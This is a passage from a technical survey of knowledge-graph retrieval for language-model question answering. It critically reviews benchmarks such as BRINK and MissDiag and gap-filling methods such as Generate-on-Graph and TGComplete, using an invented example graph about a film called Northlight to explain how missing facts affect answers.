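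The graph tools made the agent more useful because it answered many more questions. The answers it gave were about as reliable as those from plain RAG, with 43% fully correct compared with 41%. On one question, plain RAG missed some of the novels Ernest Hemingway wrote while living abroad and gave too low a total, while the agent with graph tools counted them correctly.

Neo4j, which sells graph databases, funded the study, and the researchers used its database. In a banner above an article by Htet (2026), *What is GraphRAG?*, the company promotes the study as "independent research" showing that GraphRAG makes agents "80% more truthful".

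The 80% is the increase in a net score. A fully correct answer earns 1 point and a correct but incomplete one earns 0.5. Declining earns 0, an answer that mixes true and false claims loses 0.5, and a completely wrong one loses 1. Plain RAG scored 35 out of a possible 510, and the agent with graph tools scored 63. The researchers also report a stricter score, which deducts a full point for any answer that isn't fully correct. Plain RAG did better on that score, with −31 compared with −49 for the agent.

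The gain also probably did not come from connections between articles. The agent never used the tool for finding the shortest path between two articles and rarely followed links. It mostly searched text and titles, listed sections and read the ones it needed, so a good table of contents might have been enough to produce the gain. The agent with graph tools also had an example of an efficient search sequence in its prompt, which may have helped. It used only about 10% more tokens than plain RAG.

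### Questions that need every fact

Repeated search is weak on questions that require a complete list. Baeke (2026), in *How knowledge graphs work in Foundry IQ*, gives the example "How many projects has Amira worked on?" An agent can keep finding projects but has no sure way to check that it has found them all. In a graph, a program can count the workedOn edges at Amira's node. The count is right if extraction found every project and created no duplicates.

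Microsoft tested new graph features in Foundry IQ, its service for searching an organization's documents. *Foundry IQ Knowledge Graph*, published on 17 November 2026, reports that adding these features to ordinary retrieval improved evidence recall by 43% and used 52% fewer tokens. The 43% appears to be a relative increase, since Microsoft gives another gain in percentage points. Microsoft calls the baseline "RAG alone", which leaves unclear whether the system could search repeatedly.

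A separate test used questions about companies' financial filings, such as which company has the most of something. Users of the service first define which kinds of entity and relation matter, and a language model then extracts the matching facts. Searching these facts answered 93.5% of the questions correctly and used 64% fewer tokens than RAG, which answered 26.1% correctly. RAG found 72% of the needed facts on average but the complete set for only 26.8% of the questions, and one missing fact is enough to make a count wrong.

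The percentages are consistent with a test of only 46 questions, 17 of them about counting and calculating, and the question categories suit a graph well. The result is plausible for questions of this kind, but an agent that searches repeatedly would be a harder test for the graph than ordinary RAG. On the same day, Microsoft also released Retriever 1, a model trained for repeated searching. The company says it raises recall and cuts agents' input tokens by a third, without reindexing the documents.

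## BRINK: questions whose direct answer has been removed from the graph

Real graphs usually have gaps, so they may lack some of the facts needed for a count or an answer. Most test sets, like WebQSP and CWQ, hide this problem by including only questions that their graph can answer. A graph may lack the fact that answers a question directly but still contain other facts that imply it. BRINK (Benchmark for Reasoning under Incomplete Knowledge) tests whether systems can work out such answers. Zhou and colleagues presented it at the EACL conference in March 2026, in the same paper that compared researchers' descriptions of Hits@1 with their code.

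### Why deleting random facts isn't enough

The group had already run a simpler test in *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). They deleted facts from the graph and reran three systems on WebQSP and CWQ. The systems were Think-on-Graph with Llama-2-70B, Reasoning on Graphs, and G-Retriever, which looks for parts of the graph whose text resembles the question and passes a small connected piece to the model.

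In one version of the test, the researchers deleted up to 20% of all triples at random. In another, they deleted one triple for each question, taken from one of the shortest paths between the entity in the question and the answer. The table gives the share of the official WebQSP answers that each system named.

| System | Full graph | 20% deleted at random | One path broken | No graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
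| Reasoning on Graphs | 76.8% | 72.2% | 65.4% | 50.5% |
| Think-on-Graph | 44.2% | 41.6% | 38.3% | 34.6% |
| G-Retriever | 53.4% | 50.9% | 49.4% | 29.7% |

Random deletion did little damage, probably because most of the deleted facts had nothing to do with the questions. Breaking one path lowered the score of Reasoning on Graphs by 11 points, even though many questions have several paths to the answer. But all three systems did better with a damaged graph than with no graph.

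One question asks which country Justin Bieber was born in. The researchers deleted the triple giving Bieber's nationality as Canadian. The graph still contained Bieber's birthplace, London, and the fact that this London is in Canada, but all three systems failed. Reasoning on Graphs answered "London" and G-Retriever answered "Ontario". The remaining path is better evidence than the deleted fact, because people aren't always born in the country of their nationality.

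The facts that remain after a deletion may not imply the deleted one, a weakness of this test that Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Without bornIn(Ana Ruiz, Orvale), for example, nothing in the Northlight graph indicates where Ruiz was born, so "I don't know" would be the best reply to the question about the river. Lower scores could therefore reflect poor reasoning or questions that the deletion made unanswerable.

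### From a rule to a question

BRINK deletes only facts that a pattern in the rest of the graph predicts. A program called AMIE3 searches the graph for such patterns, which it writes as rules. The paper's main example uses a rule like this:

hasParent(X, Y) ∧ hasChild(Y, Z) ⇒ hasBrother(X, Z)

X, Y and Z can be any entities, and ∧ means "and". The left-hand side of the rule is its body, and the right-hand side is its head. If X has a parent Y, and Y has a child Z, the rule predicts that Z is X's brother.

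To turn a rule into a question, the researchers follow these steps:

1. A program finds cases in which the graph contains both the body and the head. Here, these are hasParent(Justin Bieber, Jeremy Bieber), hasChild(Jeremy Bieber, Jaxon Bieber) and hasBrother(Justin Bieber, Jaxon Bieber).
2. It deletes the head, hasBrother(Justin Bieber, Jaxon Bieber), and keeps the body. It also avoids deleting any fact that another selected case needs.
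3. GPT-4 writes a question about the deleted fact, such as "Who is the brother of Justin Bieber?"
4. The program uses the original graph to list all the correct answers, in case there are several brothers.

It then removes some questions whose answers come up too often. A system with the complete graph can look up Jaxon directly, but one with the incomplete graph has to go through Jeremy.

To check that the questions were still answerable, Zhou and colleagues gave two models the remaining facts and the rule. GPT-3.5 found the deleted answer in 84% to 88% of cases, depending on the graph, and GPT-4o in 90% to 94%. Most questions are therefore answerable when a model is given the right facts and the rule, but the check doesn't show how often a model would apply the rule without being given it.

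### How reliable the rules are

AMIE3 judges a rule by how often the graph confirms it. Suppose 100 pairs of people (X, Z) fit the body of the brother rule, and the graph lists 45 of these pairs as brothers. The rule's support is the number of confirmed predictions, 45. Its confidence is the share of its predictions that the graph confirms:

confidence = 45 / 100 = 0.45.

The rule's head coverage is the share of the graph's hasBrother facts that it predicts. If the graph has 300 of these facts and the rule predicts 45 of them, its head coverage is 45/300 = 0.15.

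Zhou and colleagues kept rules with a head coverage of at least 0.1 and a confidence of at least 0.3, so a rule could pass even if the graph didn't confirm seven out of ten of its predictions. The brother rule in this example would pass with 55 of its 100 predictions unconfirmed. Some of those 55 would be sisters. For example, Justin Bieber has a sister, Jazmyn, and if the graph lists her as Jeremy's child, the rule predicts that she is Justin's brother.

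Confidence underestimates some rules, because it counts a true prediction as a failure if the graph lacks the fact. AMIE3 has a second measure, PCA confidence, that partly corrects for this by ignoring predictions about people for whom the graph lists no brother. If 25 of the 55 unconfirmed predictions are about such people, PCA confidence is 45/75 = 0.6. *GR-Agent* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a paper about the group's own system for answering these questions, reports that the minimum PCA confidence for two of BRINK's graphs was 0.4.

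Even the papers' own examples include doubtful inferences:

- If person 139 is the father of person 14, and person 205 is an uncle of person 14, BRINK infers that 139 and 205 are brothers. But 205 could be the mother's brother.
- BRINK infers that the budget of the film *Annie Hall* was in US dollars because it is an American film, New York is in the United States, and New York's economic output is measured in dollars. An American film could have a budget in another currency.
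- The *GR-Agent* paper infers that Brad Bieber is Justin's uncle because Brad has a son, Jaxon, whose brother is Justin. Those facts would suggest that Brad is Justin's father.

The official answers don't depend on these inferences, since the deleted facts were in the original graph. But a system gets credit only if it assumes that 139 and 205 are brothers, so BRINK rewards plausible guesses as well as valid deductions.

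### Three graphs and six systems

BRINK uses three graphs. Family contains artificial family trees, FB15k-237 is a small part of Freebase, and Wikidata5m is a large part of Wikidata and has about 4.6 million entities.

| Graph | Facts | Facts deleted | Rules | Questions | Questions in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 17,615 | 1,830 | 145 | 2,165 | 198 |
| FB15k-237 | 204,087 | 5,904 | 1,066 | 5,449 | 540 |
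| Wikidata5m | 20,510,107 | 32,101 | 235 | 34,651 | 3,465 |

The paper gives a limit of 30 cases per rule, which would allow at most 7,050 deletions from Wikidata5m, so the researchers must have used a different limit there.

Zhou and colleagues tested six systems. Three of them, Reasoning on Graphs, GNN-RAG and G-Retriever, were built on Llama-2-7B and trained separately on each graph's training questions. The other three, Think-on-Graph, Plan-on-Graph and StructGPT, used GPT-3.5 without further training. StructGPT gives the model a fixed set of functions for requesting data from the graph.

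Training gives a system practice with the kinds of gap that appear in the test, because the researchers split the questions at random and the same rule can lie behind questions in both sets. Reasoning on Graphs learns from the shortest paths to known answers. If the direct hasBrother facts are missing during training, those paths may run through a parent, and the system can learn the plan (hasParent, hasChild) without having to work it out. Good test results would then show that the system had learned the rule, but not that it could handle a kind of gap it had not seen in training.

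### Scoring the missing answer

A question can have several correct answers. BRINK calls the one whose fact the researchers deleted the hard answer, and uses three scores to see whether a system finds it:

- **Hits@Any** is the share of questions for which the system gives at least one correct answer.
- **Hits@Hard** is the share for which its answers include the hard answer.
- **The Hard Hits Rate** is Hits@Hard divided by Hits@Any.

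Suppose a system answers 200 questions. With the complete graph, it gives at least one correct answer to 150 of them and includes the hard answer for 135. With the incomplete graph, these numbers fall to 120 and 30.

| Score | Complete graph | Incomplete graph |
|---|---|---|
| Hits@Any | 150/200 = 75% | 120/200 = 60% |
| Hits@Hard | 135/200 = 67.5% | 30/200 = 15% |
| Hard Hits Rate | 135/150 = 90% | 30/120 = 25% |

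Hits@Any falls by only 15 points because the system can still look up the other correct answers. The Hard Hits Rate shows that it rarely finds the missing one.

However, a poor system can have a high Hard Hits Rate. If it answers only ten of the 200 questions correctly but includes the hard answer each time, its rate is 100%. The rate is also always 100% on questions with a single correct answer, provided the system gets at least one right. The rate is therefore useful only alongside one of the other scores.

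### How much the systems lost

Scores fell in almost every case when the direct facts were missing. *Explore-over-Graph* (El Khatib and Difallah, 2026) lists the F1 scores from Zhou and colleagues' Wikidata5m experiment, in which the systems could see the entities' real names. The scores are converted here to a scale of 0 to 100.

| System | Trained on the questions? | Complete graph | Incomplete graph | Points lost |
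|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on Graphs and GNN-RAG | Yes | 78–79 | 62–68 | 11–16 |
| G-Retriever | Yes | 32 | 30 | 2 |
| StructGPT | No | 81 | 40 | 41 |
| Plan-on-Graph | No | 71 | 34 | 37 |
| Think-on-Graph | No | 64 | 32 | 32 |

The scores of the three untrained systems fell by about half, although the researchers had deleted less than 0.2% of the graph. StructGPT did best with the complete graph but fell far behind Reasoning on Graphs and GNN-RAG with the incomplete one. A ranking based on complete graphs can therefore mislead anyone whose graph has gaps.

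G-Retriever's score fell little when the direct answers were removed because it was already low. G-Retriever searches by text similarity, so it often retrieves the question's entity and the answer whether or not an edge connects them. It also retrieves a lot of irrelevant material, which keeps its score low with or without those edges.

The appendix of the BRINK paper gives further figures for two systems, though it doesn't name the graph. Under the loose scoring rules common in earlier papers, F1 fell from 44.0 to 33.2 for Reasoning on Graphs and from 30.2 to 18.6 for Plan-on-Graph. Reasoning on Graphs, the trained system, again lost a smaller share of its score.

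The Hard Hits Rate fell for all six systems on both Family and FB15k-237, and it fell less for Reasoning on Graphs and GNN-RAG than for Plan-on-Graph and Think-on-Graph. The appendix gives exact figures for a seventh system, Generate-on-Graph, which has the language model supply missing facts from memory:

| Graph | Hits@Any | Hard Hits Rate | Hits@Hard (the product of the two) |
|---|---|---|---|
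| Family, complete | 60% | 96% | 58% |
| Family, incomplete | 58% | 28% | 16% |
| FB15k-237, complete | 46% | 57% | 26% |
| FB15k-237, incomplete | 20% | 23% | 5% |

On Family, Hits@Any hardly changed, but the system found the missing answer for only 16% of the questions instead of 58%. It couldn't rely on memorized facts, because the researchers had replaced all the names with numbers.

Training didn't help with every kind of rule. On FB15k-237, Reasoning on Graphs generally coped better with missing facts than Plan-on-Graph, but Plan-on-Graph did better with symmetric relations, which hold in both directions, such as "sibling". For these, a model only has to read the remaining fact backwards. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Reasoning on Graphs had fit the patterns in its training questions too closely. Plan-on-Graph's model, GPT-3.5, may also be better at this step than Llama-2-7B, which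 Reasoning on Graphs uses. Only 27 of the 1,066 rules for this graph are symmetric, so the comparison may rest on few questions.

### Finding nothing useful, or misusing the right fact

The researchers describe two typical failures. In one, the question asks for the source of an estimate of the number of mortgages in New York City. The graph gave the US Department of Housing and Urban Development as the source for Manhattan, and New York City contains Manhattan, so the same department was the expected answer. The system retrieved neither fact. It found a path through a phone number to Pace University and gave that as its answer.

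In another question, the system had to name the actor Ian Holm's spouse. It retrieved spouse(Ian Holm, Penelope Wilton) but also many paths about people nominated for the same awards as Holm. Some of these paths ended in a type of union, such as marriage or domestic partnership, and the system answered "Marriage".

Zhou and colleagues classify the second case as a reasoning failure, but answering only required reading the triple, because the deleted fact was the reverse one, spouse(Penelope Wilton, Ian Holm). Deleting one direction of a symmetric relation can evidently leave a direct answer in the graph, which BRINK was supposed to prevent.

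Across all systems and graphs, about 70% of the failures were retrieval failures, in which the system didn't find a path that supported the answer. In the other 30%, it found such a path but answered incorrectly. Better search would therefore help more than a better generator, at least with these models.

### Replacing names with numbers

A model might answer a question about Justin Bieber's brother from memory. To prevent this, most of the BRINK experiments replace each entity's name with a random number. Zhou and colleagues compared three kinds of label on FB15k-237: random numbers, Freebase's official codes (Barack Obama's is /m/02mjmr) and ordinary names. F1 was clearly higher with names, for both the complete and the incomplete graph. The official codes were hardly better than random numbers, so the models apparently couldn't connect them with what they had learned about the entities.

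The researchers conclude that the systems rely heavily on memorized knowledge. That is one possible explanation, but names also indicate what type of thing an entity is. "Marriage" is clearly not a person and "Pace University" is clearly not a government department, while the numbers 412 and 738 give no such clues. A model that picks the right path by recognizing entity types is using general knowledge rather than a memorized answer. G-Retriever also searches by text, so removing the names removes much of what it searches.

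A better test would replace each name with an invented one of the same kind, so that Justin Bieber becomes another plausible male name throughout the graph. The names would still show what kind of entity each one refers to, but the model couldn't use memorized facts about those entities.

The Wikidata5m results also suggest that the model relied little on memory. The systems had the real names in this test, yet StructGPT's F1 fell from 81 to 40 when the direct facts were missing. If GPT-3.5 had remembered most of the answers and used them, the score should have fallen much less. Many of the questions are about obscure facts, such as which series the Lumia 610 phone belongs to. A current model might remember more of them.

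### GR-Agent, the group's proposed remedy

GR-Agent searches for indirect paths without any training. It gives a language model three tools:

1. The first lists the relation paths that start from an entity, up to a number of hops that the model chooses.
2. The second fills in the relation paths the model selects with actual entities.
3. The third gives the final answer, along with the paths that support it.

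In the paper's example, the first tool returns five relation paths within two hops of Justin Bieber, including (hasParent), (hasSibling) and (hasParent, hasSon). Filling in the entities for (hasParent, hasSon) gives Justin Bieber → Jeremy Bieber → Jaxon Bieber. Because this version of the graph has hasSon instead of hasChild, the path also shows that Jaxon is male. If two hops aren't enough, the model can try three. As in Reasoning on Graphs, the model works with whole relation paths, but it chooses from paths that exist in the graph, so it doesn't have to learn the relation names first.

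Zhou and colleagues tested GR-Agent on Family and FB15k-237, running it and the other untrained systems on GPT-4o-mini. GR-Agent outperformed the other untrained systems on both graphs, and its performance fell less when facts were missing. On FB15k-237, it also had the best combination of Hits@Any and F1, ahead of Reasoning on Graphs and GNN-RAG. Its Hard Hits Rate on that graph was 63.6% for symmetric relations, compared with 50.0% for Plan-on-Graph. For rules in which one relation implies a broader one, its rate was 43.5%. Reasoning on Graphs still did better on rules that chain several relations, where indirect reasoning matters most.

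Some of the improvement may come from GR-Agent's instructions. They tell the model that real graphs are always incomplete, that it shouldn't expect to find a direct fact, and that it should consider reading relations backwards. The other systems kept their original prompts. Giving those systems the same instructions would show how much of the improvement comes from GR-Agent's tools.

The paper's example of a success also takes less reasoning than the researchers suggest. The question asks which country Calvados is in, and they describe the answer as requiring three hops, through the capital, Caen, and back. But the graph contains the fact contains(France, Calvados), which is enough on its own. The competing system that answered "Spain" failed to follow this one edge backwards.

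### Missing facts and stronger models

None of these BRINK results come from a model newer than GPT-4o-mini. El Khatib and Difallah tested newer models on WebQSP and CWQ with an older method, which deletes 40% of the facts on the paths to the answers without checking that the remaining facts still imply those answers. The table shows Hits@1 for Think-on-Graph. The GPT-4 results with a graph come from an earlier paper.

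| Model | Questions | No graph | Complete graph | Incomplete graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | WebQSP | 76.4% | 80.3% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4 | CWQ | 55.5% | 71.0% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | WebQSP | 79.1% | 86.2% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | CWQ | 74.0% | 78.0% | 74.1% |

GPT-5.5 lost only 4 points on CWQ, compared with 15 for GPT-4, probably because it could supply more of the missing facts from memory. But neither model did meaningfully better on CWQ with the incomplete graph than without any graph. On WebQSP, GPT-4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 all did worse when they used Think-on-Graph to search the incomplete graph than when they had no graph. Claude scored 78.6% with the incomplete graph and 80.7% without one.

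A different search method can still benefit somewhat from the same incomplete graph. El Khatib and Difallah's own system, which also predicts missing facts from patterns in the rest of the graph, scored 83.8% on WebQSP and 75.9% on CWQ with GPT-5.5. Without a graph, GPT-5.5 scored about five points lower on WebQSP and about two points lower on CWQ.

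## MissDiag: which missing facts do the most damage, and whether they can be filled in

BRINK tests what happens when a graph lacks the direct answer but still implies it. Real gaps can be anywhere in a graph, so in *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how much the position of the missing facts matters. They gave each system a question and a small graph of relevant facts, deleted about 30% of the facts, and asked the same question again. The system and the official answer stayed the same, so the change in score shows the effect of the deletion.

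### Four deletions on the Northlight graph

From a graph of n facts, the program deletes 0.3n, rounded to a whole number. It always deletes at least one fact and leaves at least one. There are four ways of choosing the facts:

- **At random.** Any fact can go.
- **Near the question's entity.** The program deletes facts that involve an entity in the question but not an answer.
- **By relation type.** It starts with the most common relation in the graph, then moves on to the next.
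- **Near the answer.** It starts with facts that involve an answer, then takes those one hop further away.

The five Northlight triples would lose two:

| Deletion | Triples removed | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Any two | The full path to the Sorn, in one case out of ten |
| Near the question's entity | directedBy(Northlight, Ana Ruiz), filmedIn(Northlight, Brask) | Both rivers, but no link from the film to either |
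| By relation type | liesOn(Orvale, Sorn), liesOn(Brask, Tell) | No rivers |
| Near the answer | liesOn(Orvale, Sorn), bornIn(Ana Ruiz, Orvale) | The path from the film to the Tell |

Deleting triples near the film breaks the path at its first hop, but a model that reads all the remaining triples could still guess the answer, because the question mentions a birthplace and the only birthplace in the graph lies on the Sorn. Deleting triples near the answer is worse because it removes the Sorn from the graph and leaves only the wrong river.

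### What each deletion cost

The main test used 1,050 questions from KGQAGen-10k, the cleaner Wikidata set, and 13 systems. Some were small trained networks that pick answers from the graph. Others were agents, such as Think-on-Graph, which all ran on Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers also tested language models that received all the triples in the prompt. The table gives selected results, with F1 for the complete graph and the change in points after each deletion.

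| System | Complete graph | Random | Near the question's entity | By relation type | Near the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReaRev (trained network) | 80.8 | −4.5 | +1.2 | −2.7 | −11.9 |
| NuTrea (trained network) | 77.2 | −1.9 | +9.9 | +2.7 | −12.2 |
| NSM (trained network) | 46.7 | −3.0 | +24.1 | +5.2 | −12.1 |
| Think-on-Graph | 79.5 | −7.0 | −3.9 | −6.0 | −11.4 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 79.9 | −6.8 | −2.7 | −5.8 | −11.6 |
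| Generate-on-Graph | 81.7 | −12.1 | −2.3 | −8.9 | −19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all triples in the prompt | 85.3 | −11.1 | −3.0 | −7.4 | −21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, all triples in the prompt | 90.0 | −6.7 | −1.2 | −5.5 | −17.0 |

Deleting facts near the answer did the most damage to all 13 systems, lowering their scores by 10.3 to 21.3 points. Deleting facts near the question's entity never lowered a score by more than 4.2 points, and it improved the scores of all three trained networks. NSM's F1 rose from 46.7 to 70.8, so facts around the question's entity must have been interfering with its answers. Wang, Dong and colleagues also suggest that deleting these facts can remove distractions.

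The two deletions aren't perfectly matched, however. If too few facts fit the definition, the program removes fewer than 30%, which is more likely when the definition is narrow. The graphs can also include facts around the question's entity that aren't needed for the answer, and removing those should do little harm. Unlike BRINK, MissDiag doesn't check that the remaining facts still imply the answer, so part of the loss may come from questions that the deletion made unanswerable.

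Deleting facts near the answer did the most harm whether 10%, 30% or 50% of the facts were gone, and the harm also grew fastest as more facts were deleted. Accepting answers that were worded differently but meant the same thing changed the losses from these deletions by less than one point.

The damage was greatest for questions with several answers and for small graphs. These figures are averages for the four language models that received the triples directly:

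| Questions | Complete graph | Random deletion | Deletion near the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 90.8 | −6.8 | −14.4 |
| Several answers | 54.5 | −10.4 | −30.2 |
| Small graph | 80.5 | −12.6 | −26.7 |
| Medium graph | 87.0 | −5.2 | −13.3 |
| Large graph | 89.2 | −2.9 | −7.4 |

A larger graph is more likely to contain a second route to the answer. The test also removes at least one fact from every graph, which is harsher for the smallest graphs, since a graph of two facts loses half of them. For anyone maintaining a real graph, the results suggest first checking the relations that users ask about, such as which river a town lies on, because those facts lead directly to answers.

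### Agents against a plain list of facts

With the complete graph, Qwen2.5-7B scored 85.3 when it read all the triples, compared with 79.5 with Think-on-Graph, 79.9 with Plan-on-Graph and 81.7 with Generate-on-Graph. Searching step by step lowered its score slightly, presumably because a search can drop a fact the model would have used.

Deleting facts near the answer changed the ranking. Qwen2.5-7B with the plain list fell to 64.0, while Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph scored about 68. Think-on-Graph may have benefited from falling back on the model's memory.

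This comparison doesn't show that agents are useless, because MissDiag doesn't test them on the task they were designed for, which is finding the relevant facts among millions. Every system received a small prepared graph that fits easily into a prompt, whereas all of Freebase or Wikidata would not fit. The language models in MissDiag are also small and old by the standards of late 2026.

### Filling gaps from memory

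Generate-on-Graph is meant for incomplete graphs, yet it lost almost 20 points when facts near the answer were missing. Xu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Generate-on-Graph*, had a language model both search the graph and supply facts that the graph lacks. One of their examples asks for the time zone of the place where Apple has its headquarters. The graph places the headquarters in Cupertino but has no time zone for it. The system works as follows:

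1. The model decides what it needs to know next and searches the graph around the relevant entity. Here, it finds Cupertino.
2. If the search doesn't return the fact, a keyword search picks out related triples found so far, such as the one that places Cupertino in California.
3. The model reads these triples and writes the missing one from memory, repeating this several times.
4. The model checks its own suggestions and keeps those it considers most likely to be correct, in this case timezone(Cupertino, Pacific Standard Time).
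5. The search continues with the new triple as if it had been in the graph.

This works for Cupertino because a language model has probably learned the city's time zone. If the missing fact were the birthplace of an obscure director such as Ana Ruiz, the model might invent a town, and the search would continue from that town.

Xu and colleagues deleted 40% of the facts on the paths to the answers and tested Generate-on-Graph on 1,000 questions each from WebQSP and CWQ. The figures are all its Hits@1 scores.

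| Model | Questions | No graph | Incomplete graph | Complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | CWQ | 38.8% | 44.3% | 55.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | WebQSP | 62.6% | 66.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4 | CWQ | 55.6% | 60.4% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4 | WebQSP | 75.7% | 80.3% | 84.4% |

The incomplete graph raised scores by four to six points compared with no graph, though even this gain is uncertain for GPT-3.5. El Khatib and Difallah measured 54.1% on CWQ and 76.0% on WebQSP for GPT-3.5 without a graph, about ten points more than Generate-on-Graph scored with one. In Xu and colleagues' own tests, Generate-on-Graph did worse than chain-of-thought prompting without a graph once 80% of the facts on the paths were missing.

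The invented facts also contributed little. With Qwen-1.5-72B on CWQ, the system scored 50.6% on the incomplete graph and 48.6% when it could not write new triples. Elsewhere, the paper reports 49.2% for the full system in what appears to be the same test, so the difference could be mostly noise. The system's advantage over Think-on-Graph probably comes more from planning and from searching a wider part of the graph.

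### Filling gaps from patterns

El Khatib and Difallah's system, Explore-over-Graph, predicts missing facts from the rest of the graph instead of the model's memory. It first suggests relations that an entity ought to have. If t is the entity's type and F(t, r) counts how often entities of that type have relation r, the program scores the relation as

F(t, r) / Σ F(t, k),

where the sum runs over all relations k. If most people in the graph have a bornIn edge, bornIn gets a high score for Ana Ruiz even if that edge is missing. A trained embedding model then ranks all the entities in the graph by how plausible they are as the other end of the edge, and the language model chooses among the top candidates.

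Suggesting missing relations works well. With 40% of the important facts deleted from WebQSP's graph, the right first relation was both attached to the question's entity and selected in only 35.0% of cases. With the suggested relations, this rose to 77.9%. Finding the correct entity is harder. On average, it ranked second in the complete graph, 15th with 40% of those facts deleted, and 51st with 80% deleted. For about nine in ten wrong answers at 40% deletion, the correct answer was not in any path the system found.

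On BRINK's incomplete version of Wikidata5m, Explore-over-Graph reached an F1 of 52 with GPT-3.5, better than the other untrained systems but below Reasoning on Graphs and GNN-RAG. BRINK suits this approach because its missing facts follow from patterns, which a person's birthplace usually doesn't. The embedding model could predict that Ruiz was probably born in a town, and perhaps in which country, but it would have no good basis for ranking Orvale above other towns.

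### Correct facts without a source

Ideally, a system that adds facts to a graph should be able to show where they came from. Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, tested how often this is possible. They used Xu and colleagues' method of deleting 20% or 40% of the important facts, and took 300 questions from each of the four resulting test sets. Because they knew which facts had been deleted, they could check which added facts were correct. They then looked for support in 6,040 Wikipedia articles covering the entities in the questions and on the paths to the answers.

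For each correct fact, a program searched all the articles for one that mentioned both entities. A separate language model, DeepSeek-V3, then checked whether the text stated the fact. For example, an article that mentions "James II of Cyprus" and the word "English" doesn't show that people speak English in Cyprus.

Between 76% and 96% of the correct facts had no supporting article, depending on the system and the test set, so a missing source is weak evidence that a fact is wrong. In the test with Generate-on-Graph on CWQ, which used a narrower search for passages, about 96% of the facts lacked support, whether they were correct or not.

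These figures exaggerate the problem for a person who wants to check a fact, because some of the unsupported facts would be easy to confirm elsewhere. The search covered only the running text of these articles and left out tables, other websites and databases. It also required a single article to contain both names and state the relation, so it missed facts that follow from two articles together.

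The same paper introduces TGComplete, which adds a fact only if it finds support. When the search reaches a gap, the system retrieves passages about the entity and the missing relation, extracts a candidate, and scores it:

score = 0.35a + 0.65b.

Here, a rises from 0 to 1 with the number of different articles that mention both entities, and b is 1 if the language model judges that the passages state the fact, 0.6 if it is uncertain and 0 if it judges that they don't. The fact needs a score of at least 0.5, which it always reaches when b is 1, never reaches when b is 0, and reaches when b is 0.6 only if a is about a third or more. The system also rejects facts that contradict the graph on relations with only one possible value, such as a date of birth. After a rejection, it searches again up to twice and leaves the gap open if those searches also fail.

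The table compares TGComplete with Generate-on-Graph after 40% of the important facts were deleted. Both used Qwen2.5-7B.

| Questions | System | Facts added | Match a deleted fact | Supported by a source | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | Generate-on-Graph | 507 | 2.6% | 2.3% | 39.3% |
| CWQ | TGComplete | 158 | 15.2% | 16.8% | 38.3% |
| WebQSP | Generate-on-Graph | 370 | 13.5% | 3.5% | 64.0% |
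| WebQSP | TGComplete | 257 | 21.4% | 11.7% | 68.3% |

TGComplete added fewer and better facts, but most still didn't match a deleted fact, and the independent judge found source support for fewer than one in five. TGComplete uses its own model to check facts during the search, and models tend to judge their own output leniently. When TGComplete ran on CWQ with DeepSeek-V3, that model rated 33.7% of the added facts as supported, while Qwen2.5-7B rated 14.1% of the same facts as supported. Generate-on-Graph has the same weakness, since its model also checks the facts it generates.

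TGComplete's caution also led it to reject correct facts, which made up 24.4% of its rejections on CWQ and 50.2% on WebQSP. The paper seems to use a looser standard for correctness here than in the table, so the rejected facts weren't necessarily better than the accepted ones.

The two systems' accuracy did not differ significantly on any of the four test sets. Kang and colleagues explain this by tracing where Generate-on-Graph's correct answers came from. On CWQ, the system could reach 66.1% of them through facts that were still in the graph. Another 30.5% couldn't be reached even with the added facts, so the model must have supplied them from memory. Only 3.4% depended on an added fact without a source, compared with 4.7% on WebQSP. When the researchers applied TGComplete's check to Generate-on-Graph's facts, 77% to 89% of them were rejected, but accuracy fell by no more than two points.

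For these small models, filling gaps made little difference to the answers and left many unsupported facts in the record. A stronger model would probably invent fewer false facts. The largest model in the study was DeepSeek-V3, and the researchers leave open how the comparison would turn out with frontier models.

### A limit on any rule that uses only the graph

Li and Song (2026), in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence*, prove that no hard rule, which either keeps or rejects each claim, can perfectly separate the true additions from the false ones using only the incomplete graph.

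Suppose the graph lacks the fact about Orvale's river, and a model claims that Orvale lies on the Sorn. Nothing in the graph supports or contradicts the claim. Now imagine two worlds. In world 1, Orvale lies on the Sorn. In world 2, it lies on the Aber. Nobody recorded the river in either world, so the graph is the same in both. Call the graph R, the question q and the claim c. A rule h that sees only these must give the same verdict, h(q, R, c), in both worlds:

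- If it keeps the claim, it accepts a false, unsupported claim in world 2.
- If it rejects the claim, it loses a true one in world 1.

The rule therefore can't both reject every false unsupported claim and keep every true one. Choosing the verdict at random doesn't help, because the probabilities would also have to be the same in both worlds. A better search or a larger model doesn't help either, as long as the verdict depends only on the graph.

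This simple proof applies to real systems. Graph-constrained reasoning, for example, lets a model write only paths that exist in the graph, so it blocks every true path with a missing edge. If a question needs one particular path of three facts, and the graph has a 90% chance of containing each fact, independently of the others, then the chance that the whole path is available is 0.9³, or about 73%.

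Hard rules are still reasonable if the graph is known to be complete for the relation in question, as an airline's database of its own flights might be. A system can also consult an outside source, as TGComplete does, but the same argument still applies to claims that neither the graph nor the source can settle.

Li and Song's alternative is to make unsupported claims less likely without ruling them out. If P₀(c) is the probability that the model gives a claim before consulting the graph, the new probability is proportional to

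P₀(c) · exp(−λE(c)),

where E(c) measures how poorly the graph supports the claim and λ sets how much the graph counts. Suppose the model gives the Sorn 60% and the Aber 40%, and the graph fully supports only the Aber. With λ = 1 and a penalty of E = 1 for the Sorn, the Sorn drops to 36%. A hard rule would set it to zero. The system could then search again, or tell the user that the graph doesn't confirm the answer. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how to choose good penalties or whether the method improves answers in practice.

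### Questions from real updates

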